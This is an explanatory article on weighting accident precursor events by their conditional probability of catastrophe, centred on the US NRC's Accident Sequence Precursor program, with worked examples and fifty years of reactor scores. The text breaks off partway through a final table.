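# Weighting precursor events by how close they came to catastrophe

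## What is a precursor event, and why weigh it by how close it came to disaster?

A precursor event is something that goes wrong in a hazardous system and could have formed part of a serious accident, but did not. Engineers and regulators collect such events because accidents themselves are too rare to show how safe a system is. Some regulators also estimate how likely each event was to end in disaster, and they compare or add up those estimates instead of counting reports. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this for reactors, and aviation has simpler versions. The method could be extended to AI systems next, since their worst failures would also do too much harm to wait for and learn from.

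Nuclear power illustrates the measurement problem. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five core-damage accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three units at Fukushima Daiichi) in about 15,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The rate is 3.3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The industry's entire worldwide history therefore leaves a tenfold range for the rate, and even that range depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three and whether Chernobyl belongs in the sample. A record with no accidents would also leave the rate uncertain. The chance of no core damage in 15,000 reactor-years is 86% if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and still 64% if the rate is three times as high.

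Precursors are useful because they are far more common than accidents, but some come much closer to disaster than others. On an invented railway, drivers pass a red signal twenty times a year. In a quiet year, all twenty trains stop within the spare track beyond the signal, and each overrun has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a collision. In a bad year, nineteen trains do the same, but the twentieth stops across the path of an express running four minutes late, with a 1 in 5 chance of a collision. Both years have twenty events, but the expected number of collisions is 0.0002 in the quiet year and about 0.2 in the bad one, a thousand times as many.

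### The vocabulary, on one parachute jump

The NRC's glossary of risk terms illustrates an accident sequence with a parachute jump, and the example can be extended to cover nearly all the field's terms. The jump is the *initiating event*, the disturbance that starts a possible accident sequence. At a reactor, it might be the loss of outside power. The main and reserve chutes are *barriers*, which are anything that can stop a sequence from becoming an accident, including a procedure, an alarm or a person who acts in time. The jumper's death is the *end state*, the defined bad outcome whose probability someone wants to estimate.

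An *event tree* shows a parachute jump as a line that forks at the main chute into "works" and "fails". The "fails" branch forks again in the same way at the reserve chute. Each branch of a fork has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. If each chute fails one time in 1,000, and the two failures are independent, a jumper dies once in a million jumps.

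A *precursor* is part of a possible accident sequence that did not end in the accident, such as a skydiver's main parachute failing before the reserve opens. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, describe a precursor as an accident sequence cut short at any point, and a *near-miss* as one cut short close to the end. Gnoni and Saleh concede that where to draw the line is partly subjective. A reserve that opens just above the trees is a near-miss.

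The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) retells a real example from aviation. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their approach instructions for Dulles Airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made a similar mistake and hit the same mountain, killing everyone on board.

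A precursor can be a *degraded condition* instead of an event. This is a period in which safety equipment would not have worked but was never needed. Suppose someone packs the reserve chute wrongly, and the jumper makes fifty jumps with it before an inspection finds the mistake. The main chute opens every time, but the chance of death over those fifty jumps was nearly 5%, when it should have been 1 in 20,000. Gnoni and Saleh give the industrial example of a nuclear plant whose emergency power system has failed while the main supply still works. They add that people are less likely to report degraded conditions, such as a corroded safety valve or rust on an aircraft's skin, because nothing has visibly happened.

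Multiplying the failure rates underestimates the risk when several barriers can fail for one shared reason, which is called *common-cause failure*. Suppose damp in the locker causes one in ten main-chute failures, and in half of those cases it also ruins the reserve. The reserve then fails about one time in 20 when the main chute has failed, and the once-in-a-million death becomes about fifty times more likely. Precursors can reveal this kind of error. The National Academy of Engineering points out that if a risk model wrongly treats two failures as independent, precursors that involve both will occur more often than the model predicts.

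### The sum behind the scores

All weighted scoring rests on one identity. Let λₖ be the number of times a year that precursors of kind k occur, and pₖ the probability of catastrophe given that one has occurred. The expected number of catastrophes a year is then

F = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₙpₙ

For the invented railway, with three kinds of signal overrun and rates averaged over many years, the sum looks like this:

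| Kind of overrun | Times a year | Chance of collision, given the overrun | Expected collisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops within the spare track | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Runs into a junction, no train near | 1 | 1 in 500 | 0.002 |
| Runs into the path of another train | 0.05 | 1 in 5 | 0.01 |
| All | 21.05 | | 0.0122 |

That comes to one collision about every 82 years. Overruns that stop within the spare track make up 95% of the events but less than 2% of the danger. Overruns into another train's path happen once every twenty years but account for 82% of the danger.

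One of the identity's two conditions is that the kinds of precursor must not overlap, or the total counts the same danger twice. This condition is easy to violate. Wheatley and colleagues estimate the accident rate by adding up the conditional probabilities of the precursors that occurred and dividing by the years of operation. They warn that scoring Three Mile Island as a 1 because core damage followed over-counts, since the same circumstances would not always have led to core damage. On the railway, suppose an overrun into another train's path has a 0.2 probability of ending in a collision. If each overrun scores 0.2 when it ends safely and 1 when it ends in a collision, the average score is 0.36 instead of the true 0.2.

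Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, showed that the plain sum of conditional probabilities overestimates the rate of severe core damage. A later Los Alamos paper, *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, compared the plain sum with three other estimators, using reactor data from 1990 to 1993. The true rate is unknown, so the paper could compare the estimators only with one another.

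The kinds must also cover every path to the catastrophe. An unlisted path adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is, so gaps make the total too low. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's risk models had missed 30% of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010.

### Why a plain count misleads

The expected number of catastrophes equals the number of events times their average probability of ending in one, so a count of events tracks the danger only as long as that average stays constant. If the railway retrains its drivers and halves the overruns that stop within the spare track, its event count drops by 48% but its expected collisions drop by less than 1%.

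The best-known reason for thinking it is enough to count events is the accident pyramid, or safety triangle. Herbert Heinrich, an early researcher of industrial accidents, published it in 1931. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* gives his ratio as 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury, drawn from work with around 1,500 organisations. Later safety managers concluded from it that the ratio is roughly stable, and that small and large accidents share their causes, so eliminating the small ones will also eliminate the large ones.

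The triangle shape is fairly well supported. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes that some form of pyramid appears in most countries' accident statistics. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) ran a much better test than Heinrich could have, using data from more than 25,000 US mines over 13 years. A mine with more minor incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next, and the link weakened as the incidents became less severe, as the triangle implies. But whether the triangle appeared depended on how they divided injuries into grades of severity. An association of this kind can also arise without shared causes. A badly run mine may have more sprained ankles and more roof falls, even if we can learn nothing about the roof from the sprains.

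The evidence on causes is mixed, but for deaths it leans against Heinrich. Yorio and Moore cite studies on both sides. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 serious non-fatal ones and found that the fatal ones differed in both type and contributing factors. The sample was small, though the investigators examined each accident site. Hale, in *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents*, argues that the belief that studying minor accidents prevents major ones is only partly true, and misleading when people stretch it further. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, describe industries whose injury figures have levelled off but that are still sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents. The injury figures were presumably accurate, but they didn't measure the risk of those accidents.

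The number of reports also depends partly on how willing people are to report. US pilots who report an incident to the national Aviation Safety Reporting System gain limited immunity from penalties, and Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, observes that the number of reports in such voluntary systems changes with incentives. Gnoni and Saleh conclude that the number of reported near-misses is not a credible sign of either safety or danger, and that managers should never set a target of reducing it.

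### Harm, potential harm and closeness

In an example from Gnoni and Saleh, a crane operator drops a heavy load on a building site, and nobody is underneath. A score for this event might express three different things. The actual harm is a damaged load. The potential harm is the death of anyone standing below. Closeness is how little stood between the event and that death, and unlike the other two, it depends on why nobody was underneath. A fence may have kept people out, or the crew may simply have been at lunch.

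Gnoni and Saleh list potential severity and closeness as separate criteria for ranking events, along with how often an event recurs and whether a barrier or chance stopped it. They advise against relying on any single criterion. A single criterion can rank events badly. Ranking by actual harm alone would put a sprained ankle above the dropped load. Ranking by potential harm alone would treat every signal overrun on the railway the same, because any of them could in principle kill a trainload of people. Ranking by closeness alone would put two cars that almost touch in a car park level with two airliners that almost touch in the air.

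The 2011 tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daini plant as well as the Daiichi plant a few miles away, where three cores melted. According to Wheatley and colleagues, Daini escaped core damage because one of its four external power lines survived and its operators did outstanding work. A count of damaged cores therefore leaves Daini out, even though any sensible measure of closeness to disaster would rank it near the top.

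The NRC deals with severity by fixing one end state, core damage, and scoring only how close an event came to it. Aviation schemes combine the severity of the plausible accident with the state of the remaining barriers. Fixing the end state gives a simpler score but loses some information. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both count as core damage, though Three Mile Island could have been far worse. Wheatley and colleagues therefore suggest that analysts also measure how close an event came to a large release of radioactivity.

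### Where to set the reporting threshold

Before anyone can weigh an event, someone has to report it, and that requires a rule about what counts as a precursor. The National Academy of Engineering volume from a 2003 workshop across aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and health care uses a deliberately broad definition: "the conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the word only for events above a set level of severity, such as a chance of core damage greater than one in a million.

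The committee warned that if the reporting threshold is high or very precise, dangerous events go unreported, especially ones nobody foresaw. Tamuz describes a near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York that air traffic controllers did not report because it fell outside the formal definition of an operational error. The committee also warned that a low threshold lets in so many false alarms that they overwhelm the system and people come to think it useless. The Aviation Safety Reporting System was receiving about 2,900 reports a month at the time and had the staff to log only 15 to 20% of them. The committee added that a precise definition may be impossible for new or immature technologies and for systems without quantitative risk analysis. It thought that even a strict system may need a way for people to report something severe that fits no category.

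Gnoni and Saleh prefer to collect events broadly and filter them afterwards, and weighting makes that approach more manageable. Lowering the threshold can double the number of events counted, but it barely changes the weighted total if the weights are estimated correctly, because the extra events have almost no weight.

That proviso is the difficult part. The committee calls a precursor that ends harmlessly ambiguous evidence, because something went wrong and yet the system withstood it. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA had repeatedly seen insulating foam strike its shuttles (cameras recorded strikes on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images), and each safe return made the next strike look more normal. But even if every strike carried a 5% chance of destroying the shuttle, sixty safe returns in a row would still occur about one time in twenty.

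## How does the US nuclear regulator calculate how close a reactor came to core damage?

The NRC's method descends from the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which used event trees to estimate how often American reactors would have severe accidents. In 1978 a review panel, the Lewis Committee, urged the NRC to apply the same kind of analysis to real precursors as they occurred, and to have other experts check the results. The NRC had no programme for this in March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and part of the core melted. A valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. The NRC later estimated that the Davis-Besse event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage.

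The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program in response to an official inquiry into Three Mile Island, which concluded that both the NRC and the industry had to study operating experience systematically. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the agency's commissioners moved the program to its research office in 1998 and insisted that it stay independent of the staff who license reactors.

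### Which events get an analysis

US law obliges plant operators to send the NRC a "licensee event report" after certain kinds of failure or disturbance. Idaho National Laboratory, a government laboratory under contract to the NRC, reads these reports, about 100 to 200 a year recently, and keeps any that meet at least one of five criteria:

- The reactor made an unplanned emergency shutdown, called a trip or scram, and something else went wrong, such as control rods failing to insert.
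- The reactor tripped because of a disturbance that can lead to core damage, such as a loss of outside power, a leak of reactor coolant or a burst steam-generator tube.
- A safety system, such as emergency cooling or emergency power, could not have done its job.
- The operator's own risk model puts the event at 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) or higher.
- The reviewers think, from experience, that the event could have led to core damage.

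The last criterion is a catch-all of the kind the National Academy of Engineering thought even a strict reporting system might need. The program does not cover security events.

This screening removes about 85% of the reports. In 2024, it removed 141 of 165 and left 24 for an NRC analyst to examine, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

The analyst can often dismiss an event without a full analysis. One way is to run a simple calculation that assumes the worst, for instance that a faulty pump would have failed completely for the whole period. If the result is still below the threshold, the analyst can dismiss the event. The analyst can also dismiss a fault if the equipment would still have worked, or if it was out of action for less time than the plant's operating rules allow. At Dresden 2 in Illinois, staff found air in the pipes of an emergency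 cooling system, but a contractor showed that the system would have worked anyway. At Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland, a diesel generator was out of action for nine days when the rules allowed fourteen. The analyst ran the risk model on this fault as a check and got 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the threshold.

Analysts also use scores from another NRC programme, the Significance Determination Process, which rates failings by plant operators, such as a botched repair. It usually rates one failing at a time, whereas an ASP analysis has to include everything that was wrong at the same time, whoever was to blame. Under NRC guidance, analysts therefore can't use a score if the reactor tripped, or if the rating left out other equipment that was also out of action.

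Borrowing the results of inspection findings avoids doing the same work twice, and eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from such findings. The drawback is that the official result is then a colour instead of a number. Most of those findings were rated white, which covers a tenfold range of probability.

### The two probabilities

The NRC calculates one of two probabilities, depending on whether an initiating event occurred. If one did, it uses the *conditional core damage probability*, or CCDP:

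CCDP = P(core damage, given the initiating event and the failures that occurred)

For a degraded condition, the analyst instead calculates the *increase in core damage probability*, or ΔCDP:

ΔCDP = P(core damage during the outage, with the equipment failed) − P(core damage over the same time, with the plant in its normal state)

The outage often begins long before anyone notices it. If a diesel generator fails its monthly test, investigators may conclude that it would have failed at any time since the last successful test. The NRC then counts all of that time as part of the outage, up to one year.

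If a reactor trips while equipment is faulty, the analyst should calculate both figures, and the higher one becomes the official score. Adding them would mix two different measures and could count the same danger twice.

In either calculation, the NRC treats the failures that occurred as certain and gives equipment that worked its ordinary chance of failing. The score therefore estimates how often the same disturbance, with the same known failures, would end in core damage if it happened repeatedly. If the calculation also treated the successes as certain, every precursor would score zero, because the core survived. If it ignored what was known about the failures, every loss of outside power at a given plant would get the same score, whether or not the emergency generators had failed.

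The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) of a related fault at South Texas 1 reports that the reactor lost its outside power in July 2024, and that all three of its diesel generators started and supplied power. In an NRC inspection report, *South Texas Project Electric Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), an analyst set the frequency of that kind of power loss to 1 and of every other initiating event to 0, and got a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. When the analyst replaced the industry-wide failure rates for diesel generators with the plant's own and changed nothing else, the CCDP fell to just under 10⁻⁶. More than half of the original CCDP must therefore have come from paths in which diesels fail, although none failed that day.

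### A worked example with two diesel generators

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it still needs cooling, and most of the cooling pumps need electricity. Suppose a plant loses its outside power. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the electric pumps, and a separate pump that runs on the reactor's steam. If all three fail, restoring outside power in time can still prevent core damage.

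The numbers in this example are invented. Each diesel has a 0.03 probability of failing, the steam-driven pump has a 0.05 probability of failing, and the probability that outside power does not return in time is 0.2. In this event tree, core damage occurs only if every barrier fails, so the CCDP is the product of the four probabilities. The table shows how the CCDP changes depending on what else went wrong.

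| What happened besides the loss of outside power | Calculation | CCDP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One diesel failed | 1 × 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One diesel failed, from a fault the other may share | 1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻³ |

One failed diesel generator makes the score 33 times higher, because its probability of failure rises from 0.03 to 1. So the more reliable a barrier normally is, the more its failure raises the score.

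The last row allows for common-cause failure. If a bad batch of fuel stopped one diesel, the other may have the same fuel in its tank. In that case 0.03 would be too low an estimate of the other diesel's chance of failing, even though it ran on the day. Raising that chance to 0.1 more than triples the score.

Now suppose that the plant never loses outside power, but one diesel is out of action for 30 days. If the plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year on average, the increase in risk is

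ΔCDP = 0.03 × (30/365) × (3 × 10⁻⁴ − 9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷

The first two terms give the chance of losing power during those 30 days. The bracket is the extra chance of core damage, if power is lost, from having one diesel instead of two. If the diesel were out for 60 days, the result would double to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC's threshold for a precursor is 10⁻⁶, so this fault would become a precursor after about 42 days, even with no other change in the plant.

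The example considers only one kind of disturbance. In a real analysis of faulty equipment, the analyst adds up the extra risk from every disturbance in the plant's model. The frequencies of these disturbances come largely from experience. For example, *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) uses records from US plants to estimate how often reactors lose outside power and how long the power takes to return.

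### Fitting the model to the event

For a full analysis, the NRC starts from its own computer model of the plant, called a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model. The analyst works out what happened, compares it with the model and changes the model, sometimes substantially, where the two don't match. For one fault at South Texas 1, the analyst changed the model to require one out of two relief valves for emergency cooling, because engineering calculations showed that one was enough. The analyst also added ways of releasing steam that the model had left out.

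The first estimate assumes that the crew recovers none of the important failures. The analyst then considers what the crew could have done, including repairs. Suppose the failed diesel in the invented plant needed only someone to close a switch by hand, and the analyst judges that the crew would do this in time nine times out of ten. The diesel's failure probability is then 0.1 instead of 1, so this judgement about the crew lowers the score tenfold, from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

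For this reason, the NRC asks for evidence before it gives credit for a recovery. To get credit for a backup pump, for instance, a plant must show that it had written procedures for using the pump, had trained its operators to use it, and would have had enough time to do so. It must also consider whether setting up the pump would have taken people away from other repairs. The plant gets no credit for equipment it installed after the event.

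Most of the models also leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, although the NRC added earthquakes to all of them by the end of 2017 and high winds in 2020. Analysts have to estimate the missing risks separately, often from the operator's own studies, and sometimes they can judge only whether those risks would push the event over the threshold.

A second analyst and the branch chief review every event that passes the initial screening, and division managers also review those that exceed the threshold. Since 2024, the NRC has sent every preliminary precursor analysis to the plant's operator, which has 30 days to comment. Before that, it sent only analyses with scores of 10⁻⁴ or more.

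An operator knows its plant better than anyone else, though it also has an interest in a lower score. After the NRC drafted its analysis of the faulty relief valve at South Texas 1, the operator told the agency about a power source that the draft did not mention. Byrd, the NRC project manager who sent the final analysis to the operator, noted that the plant had procedures and training for using this source.

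### Overlapping outages

Two faults can be much more dangerous together than apart. The NRC calls outages that overlap in time *windowed events*. In one of its examples, a diesel generator fails a monthly test after the other diesel has spent five days of that month in maintenance.

The invented plant had one working diesel for 25 of the 30 days, and the extra risk over those days is 6 × 10⁻⁷. For the other five days, the overlap left it with no working diesel, so a loss of outside power would have led to core damage with probability 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 100. Those five days add 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, about seven times as much as the other 25. The month's total is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, well above the precursor line. With only a single failed diesel for all 30 days, the total would have stayed below that line.

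How long an equipment outage lasts matters as much as whether it overlaps with another. At Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee in May 2024, an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled one of the plant's two residual heat removal trains while the other was in maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later. Inspectors rated the mistake green, the lowest risk grade.

An overlap can also raise the score of a trip that went smoothly. In another of the NRC's examples, a reactor trips and its normal cooling works, so it doesn't need the emergency cooling pump. Twenty days later the pump fails a test, and engineers conclude that it would also have failed on the day of the trip. The analyst then scores the trip with the pump counted as unavailable.

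At South Texas 1, a loose electrical connection meant that operators could not have opened one of the reactor's two relief valves by hand from November 2021 to November 2024. If other cooling fails, the crew can pump cold water into the reactor and let hot water out through either valve, a method called feed and bleed. The NRC counted one year of that period, during which the other valve was also out of service for about 36 hours.

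In the plant model, the faulty valve increased the risk by 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Nearly half of that came from a single path, in which a hurricane with winds of 130 to 156 miles an hour cuts off outside power, and the backup feedwater pumps and feed-and-bleed cooling both fail. No such hurricane struck the plant. The model did not include internal fires, so the analyst added 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ for them from the operator's own study, which was just enough to bring the fault to the precursor threshold. Four other outages, mostly in the systems that supply cooling water, had overlapped with the valve fault during the year. They added 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, bringing the total to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Without the faulty valve, none of the four would have reached even half the threshold.

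The models already include an average amount of planned maintenance, so the analyst has to avoid counting it twice. In a worked case from the NRC, one diesel is out of action for three months, and the model's average implies that the other will be in maintenance for about 32 hours of that time. If the second diesel was actually in maintenance for 15 hours, the model already covers it. If instead the first diesel is out for 15 days and the second is in maintenance for seven of them, the average covers only about five hours. (The NRC's own calculation gives 2.5 hours because it multiplies by seven days instead of 15, but the conclusion is the same.) The analyst then splits the outage, treats the second diesel as certainly available for eight days and certainly unavailable for seven, and adds the results.

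Analysts still miss some overlaps. They look for them mainly in the plant's other event reports, going back a year at most, but operators don't usually have to file a report when one of several duplicate pumps or generators fails. Analysts learn of some unreported failures from inspection reports and conversations with the NRC's regional staff. If a report of an overlapping fault arrives after the analysis is complete, the NRC does not redo the analysis, but it considers the overlap when it assesses the newly reported fault.

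### Thresholds and colours

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page lists the names and colours for each range of scores. The names come from the ASP program and the colours from the Significance Determination Process, which uses the same scale.

| CCDP or ΔCDP | Name | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not a precursor | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Precursor | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Precursor | Yellow |
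| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Important precursor | Red |
| 10⁻³ or more | Significant precursor | Red |

A score exactly on a boundary belongs to the higher range. In the invented plant, having one diesel generator out of action would be rated green if it lasted 30 days and white if it lasted 60. A loss of outside power with one failed diesel would be an important precursor, or a significant precursor if the other diesel might have the same fault. The NRC includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

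The threshold for an initiating event may be higher than 10⁻⁶, because at many plants even a routine reactor trip with no damage to safety equipment can score above that. To keep such trips from crowding out more serious events, the NRC compares each initiating event with two benchmark accidents at the same plant, both of which assume that all the safety equipment is sound. In one, the plant loses its main feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor, and cannot restore it. In the other, it permanently loses the use of its condenser, which turns the steam back into water. The threshold for an initiating event at that plant is the higher of the two benchmark scores, or 10⁻⁶ if both are lower.

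### Two power failures in 2024

On the morning of 24 July 2024, a fire started in the switchyard that connects the South Texas plant to the grid. It began in a shunt reactor, a large device for controlling voltage that was filled with about 15,700 gallons of oil. NRC inspectors found that the company running the switchyard had moved the device in 2014 to a place near both lines that supplied Unit 1 with outside power. Smoke can conduct electricity when it contains ionised gas, and the plume short-circuited first one line and then the other, although the two supplies were supposed to be independent.

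Unit 1 tripped and, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 24, 2024* (2024), had no outside power for more than 15 minutes. The three diesels and all four backup feedwater pumps started. Only a relief valve on one of the steam generators malfunctioned. But no one had yet discovered the loose connection on the relief valve needed for feed and bleed.

The NRC calculated a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, rounded to 4 × 10⁻⁶ in its annual report. Without the loose connection, it would have been 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. The inspection report's figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ came from slightly different inputs and methods. In that calculation, about 85% of the risk came from a path on which outside power returns but all the backup feedwater pumps fail, and so does feed and bleed.

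Four months earlier, on 21 March, a main transformer had failed and caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The reactor tripped, and the fire badly damaged a second transformer, leaving half of the plant's safety equipment dependent on a diesel generator. The feedwater control system then switched to manual, so too much water flowed and cooled the reactor too quickly. Pressure fell far enough to trigger the signal for emergency water injection but recovered before the pumps injected any. Plant staff put the fire out in 41 minutes. The NRC calculated a CCDP of 6 × 10⁻⁶.

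The South Texas event counts as a precursor and the Waterford transformer fire does not, even though the fire scored higher, because the threshold differs by plant. To count at Waterford, an initiating event must score higher than the more dangerous of the two benchmark accidents, which scores 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ there. The fire scored only a third of that. The South Texas event qualified, so the threshold at that plant must have been below its score of 4 × 10⁻⁶.

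The rule is a reasonable way to choose which events deserve an analyst's time, but it makes the list of precursors a poor guide to which events were most dangerous. A plant that is more vulnerable to a loss of feedwater has a higher threshold, so a trip there can be left off the list even if it was riskier than a listed trip at another plant. The threshold for faulty equipment doesn't vary by plant. If a broken pump at Waterford had raised the chance of core damage by the same 6 × 10⁻⁶ without a trip, the NRC would have called it a precursor. Adding up the scores of the listed precursors also leaves out the Waterford fire, which would have contributed more than the South Texas power loss.

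## What have fifty years of nuclear scores shown?

The scores go back to 1969, ten years before the NRC set up the ASP program, because its contractors began by reviewing old event reports. Since 1969, 57 events have scored 10⁻³ or more, the threshold for a significant precursor. The NRC leaves Three Mile Island off its list of significant precursors because that accident ended in core damage. The table gives the two highest scores and a selection of the others.

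| Date | Plant | What went wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1, Alabama | A fire in the cables disabled all the emergency core cooling | 4 × 10⁻¹ |
| March 1978 | Rancho Seco, California | Instruments lost power, feedwater stopped and a steam generator dried out | 3 × 10⁻¹ |
| December 1977 | Davis-Besse, Ohio | Operators lost control of both emergency feedwater pumps during a test | 3 × 10⁻² |
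| May 1979 | Oyster Creek, New Jersey | The feedwater pump stopped and a backup cooling system failed | 3 × 10⁻² |
| March 1971 | La Crosse, Wisconsin | A switchyard fire cut off outside power for an hour | 2 × 10⁻² |
| June 1985 | Davis-Besse | With main feedwater lost, operators shut off the emergency supply by mistake | 1 × 10⁻² |
| April 1991 | Shearon Harris, North Carolina | Broken valves and drains would have diverted emergency cooling water | 6 × 10⁻³ |
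| February 1996 | Catawba 2, South Carolina | Outside power failed, and half the safety equipment had no electricity for over two hours | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel, along with other faults | 6 × 10⁻³ |

The Browns Ferry fire began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks in a wall. Unit 1 lost the ability to monitor its core's power, and the crew kept the core cool with pumps from two other systems. At Rancho Seco, drifting instruments falsely showed that the steam generator held enough water, so operators were slow to open the backup supply.

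The 57 scores add up to 1.06, and Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for 0.7 of that, or 66%. Five events tie for third place at 3 × 10⁻², and in four of them the emergency feedwater pumps had failed or could not draw enough water.

Sorting the list by decade gives these totals:

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of their scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 1970s | 40 | 1.00 |
| 1980s | 12 | 0.044 |
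| 1990s | 3 | 0.011 |
| 2000s | 1 | 0.006 |
| 2010 to 2024 | 0 | 0 |

The latest entry is the 2002 event at Davis-Besse. For fiscal year 2025, the NRC also found no abnormal occurrences at commercial reactors to report to Congress.

Changes in method explain some of this decline. Until 1992 analysts used simplified calculations, which the NRC thinks may have overstated the risk of some events. If every score before 1992 were ten times too high, thirteen events from the 1970s would still be significant, compared with four from all the years since. Even with a correction this large, there would still be a big drop around 1980, which happened while the number of reactors was growing. But there would be no clear decline after 1980, since the corrected list would have one event in the 1980s, two in the 1990s and one in the 2000s.

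The bias is the opposite for small precursors, whose early counts are probably too low. In the 1970s and 1980s, analysts usually dismissed the failure of one pump or generator if a duplicate still worked, but later experience showed that such a failure can score above 10⁻⁶. The NRC itself advises against judging the industry's safety from precursor data alone.

### The decade to 2024

Six of the ten precursors that the NRC found in 2024 involved emergency diesel generators. Two of those six came from the same broken diesel at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which the NRC counted once for each of the plant's two reactors.

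The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report*, released in June 2026, lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years in the program's history. Only two scored 10⁻⁴ or more. Both were losses of outside power, and together they account for about 65% of the decade's total risk from precursors.

Each of the two big events scored at least 10⁻⁴ but less than 10⁻³, so given those percentages, the scores of all 74 precursors must add up to between about 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻³. Even the upper figure is less than a hundredth of the score for the Browns Ferry fire.

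Besides counting events, the NRC tracks their total risk with an *ASP index*, which is the risk from all of a year's precursors averaged over the country's plants. If a fault lasts from one year into the next, the NRC spreads the fault's risk over its full duration.

In an invented year, 95 reactors have ten precursors, each scoring 3 × 10⁻⁶. The total is 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the average per plant is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The next year also has ten precursors, but one of them scores 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the index rises elevenfold even though the count is unchanged. The drawback of this sensitivity is that one or two severe events can determine the index for a whole decade.

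The NRC tests both the counts and the index for trends. For each it calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a trend at least as strong as the one observed. It recognises a trend only when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

| What the NRC tested, 2015 to 2024 | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of precursors | 0.6 | No trend |
| Precursors scoring 10⁻⁴ or more | 0.6 | No trend |
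| Diesel generator failures | 0.2 | No trend |
| Precursors at boiling-water reactors | 0.05 | Decreasing |
| ASP index | 0.7 | No trend |

The decrease at boiling-water reactors is weak evidence of improvement. It only just meets the standard for statistical significance, and the NRC tested nine groups of precursors. If the groups were independent, the chance of at least one such result by luck would be 37%. The groups overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide.

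The result for diesel generators may hide a real problem. Diesel failures caused 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the highest three-year total on record, from 1990 to 1992. The NRC notes the increase but concludes from the lack of any rising trend that its oversight and the operators' risk management remain effective. That conclusion is stronger than the tests support, because they can easily miss a real increase in only ten years of data. Over the much longer period from 1969 to 2023, the fall in the number of precursors is far too large to be chance.

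### From scores to an accident rate

Analysts have also used the scores to estimate how often reactors will suffer core damage. The simplest way is to divide the sum of the scores by the reactor-years of operation.

Minarick and Kukielka (1982) of Oak Ridge National Laboratory applied this approach to events from 1969 to 1979 in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 event reports, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. For each precursor, they drew one event tree of what happened and another of an accident the same failures could have led to. Fifty-two events scored 10⁻³ or more, and about 38% of those involved human error.

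They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The United States had about 70 reactors by then, so this rate implied an accident there every three to eight years.

Three Mile Island, which scored 1, accounted for about half of the estimate. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre responsible for the work, asked in the preface whether anyone could say if such an accident should be expected every four years or every hundred. He thought the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

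We can reconstruct roughly where the rest came from. If one accident makes up half of 4.5 × 10⁻³, the period must have had about 440 reactor-years. The other figures here use the scores on the NRC's current list.

| Source | Sum of scores | Contribution per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |
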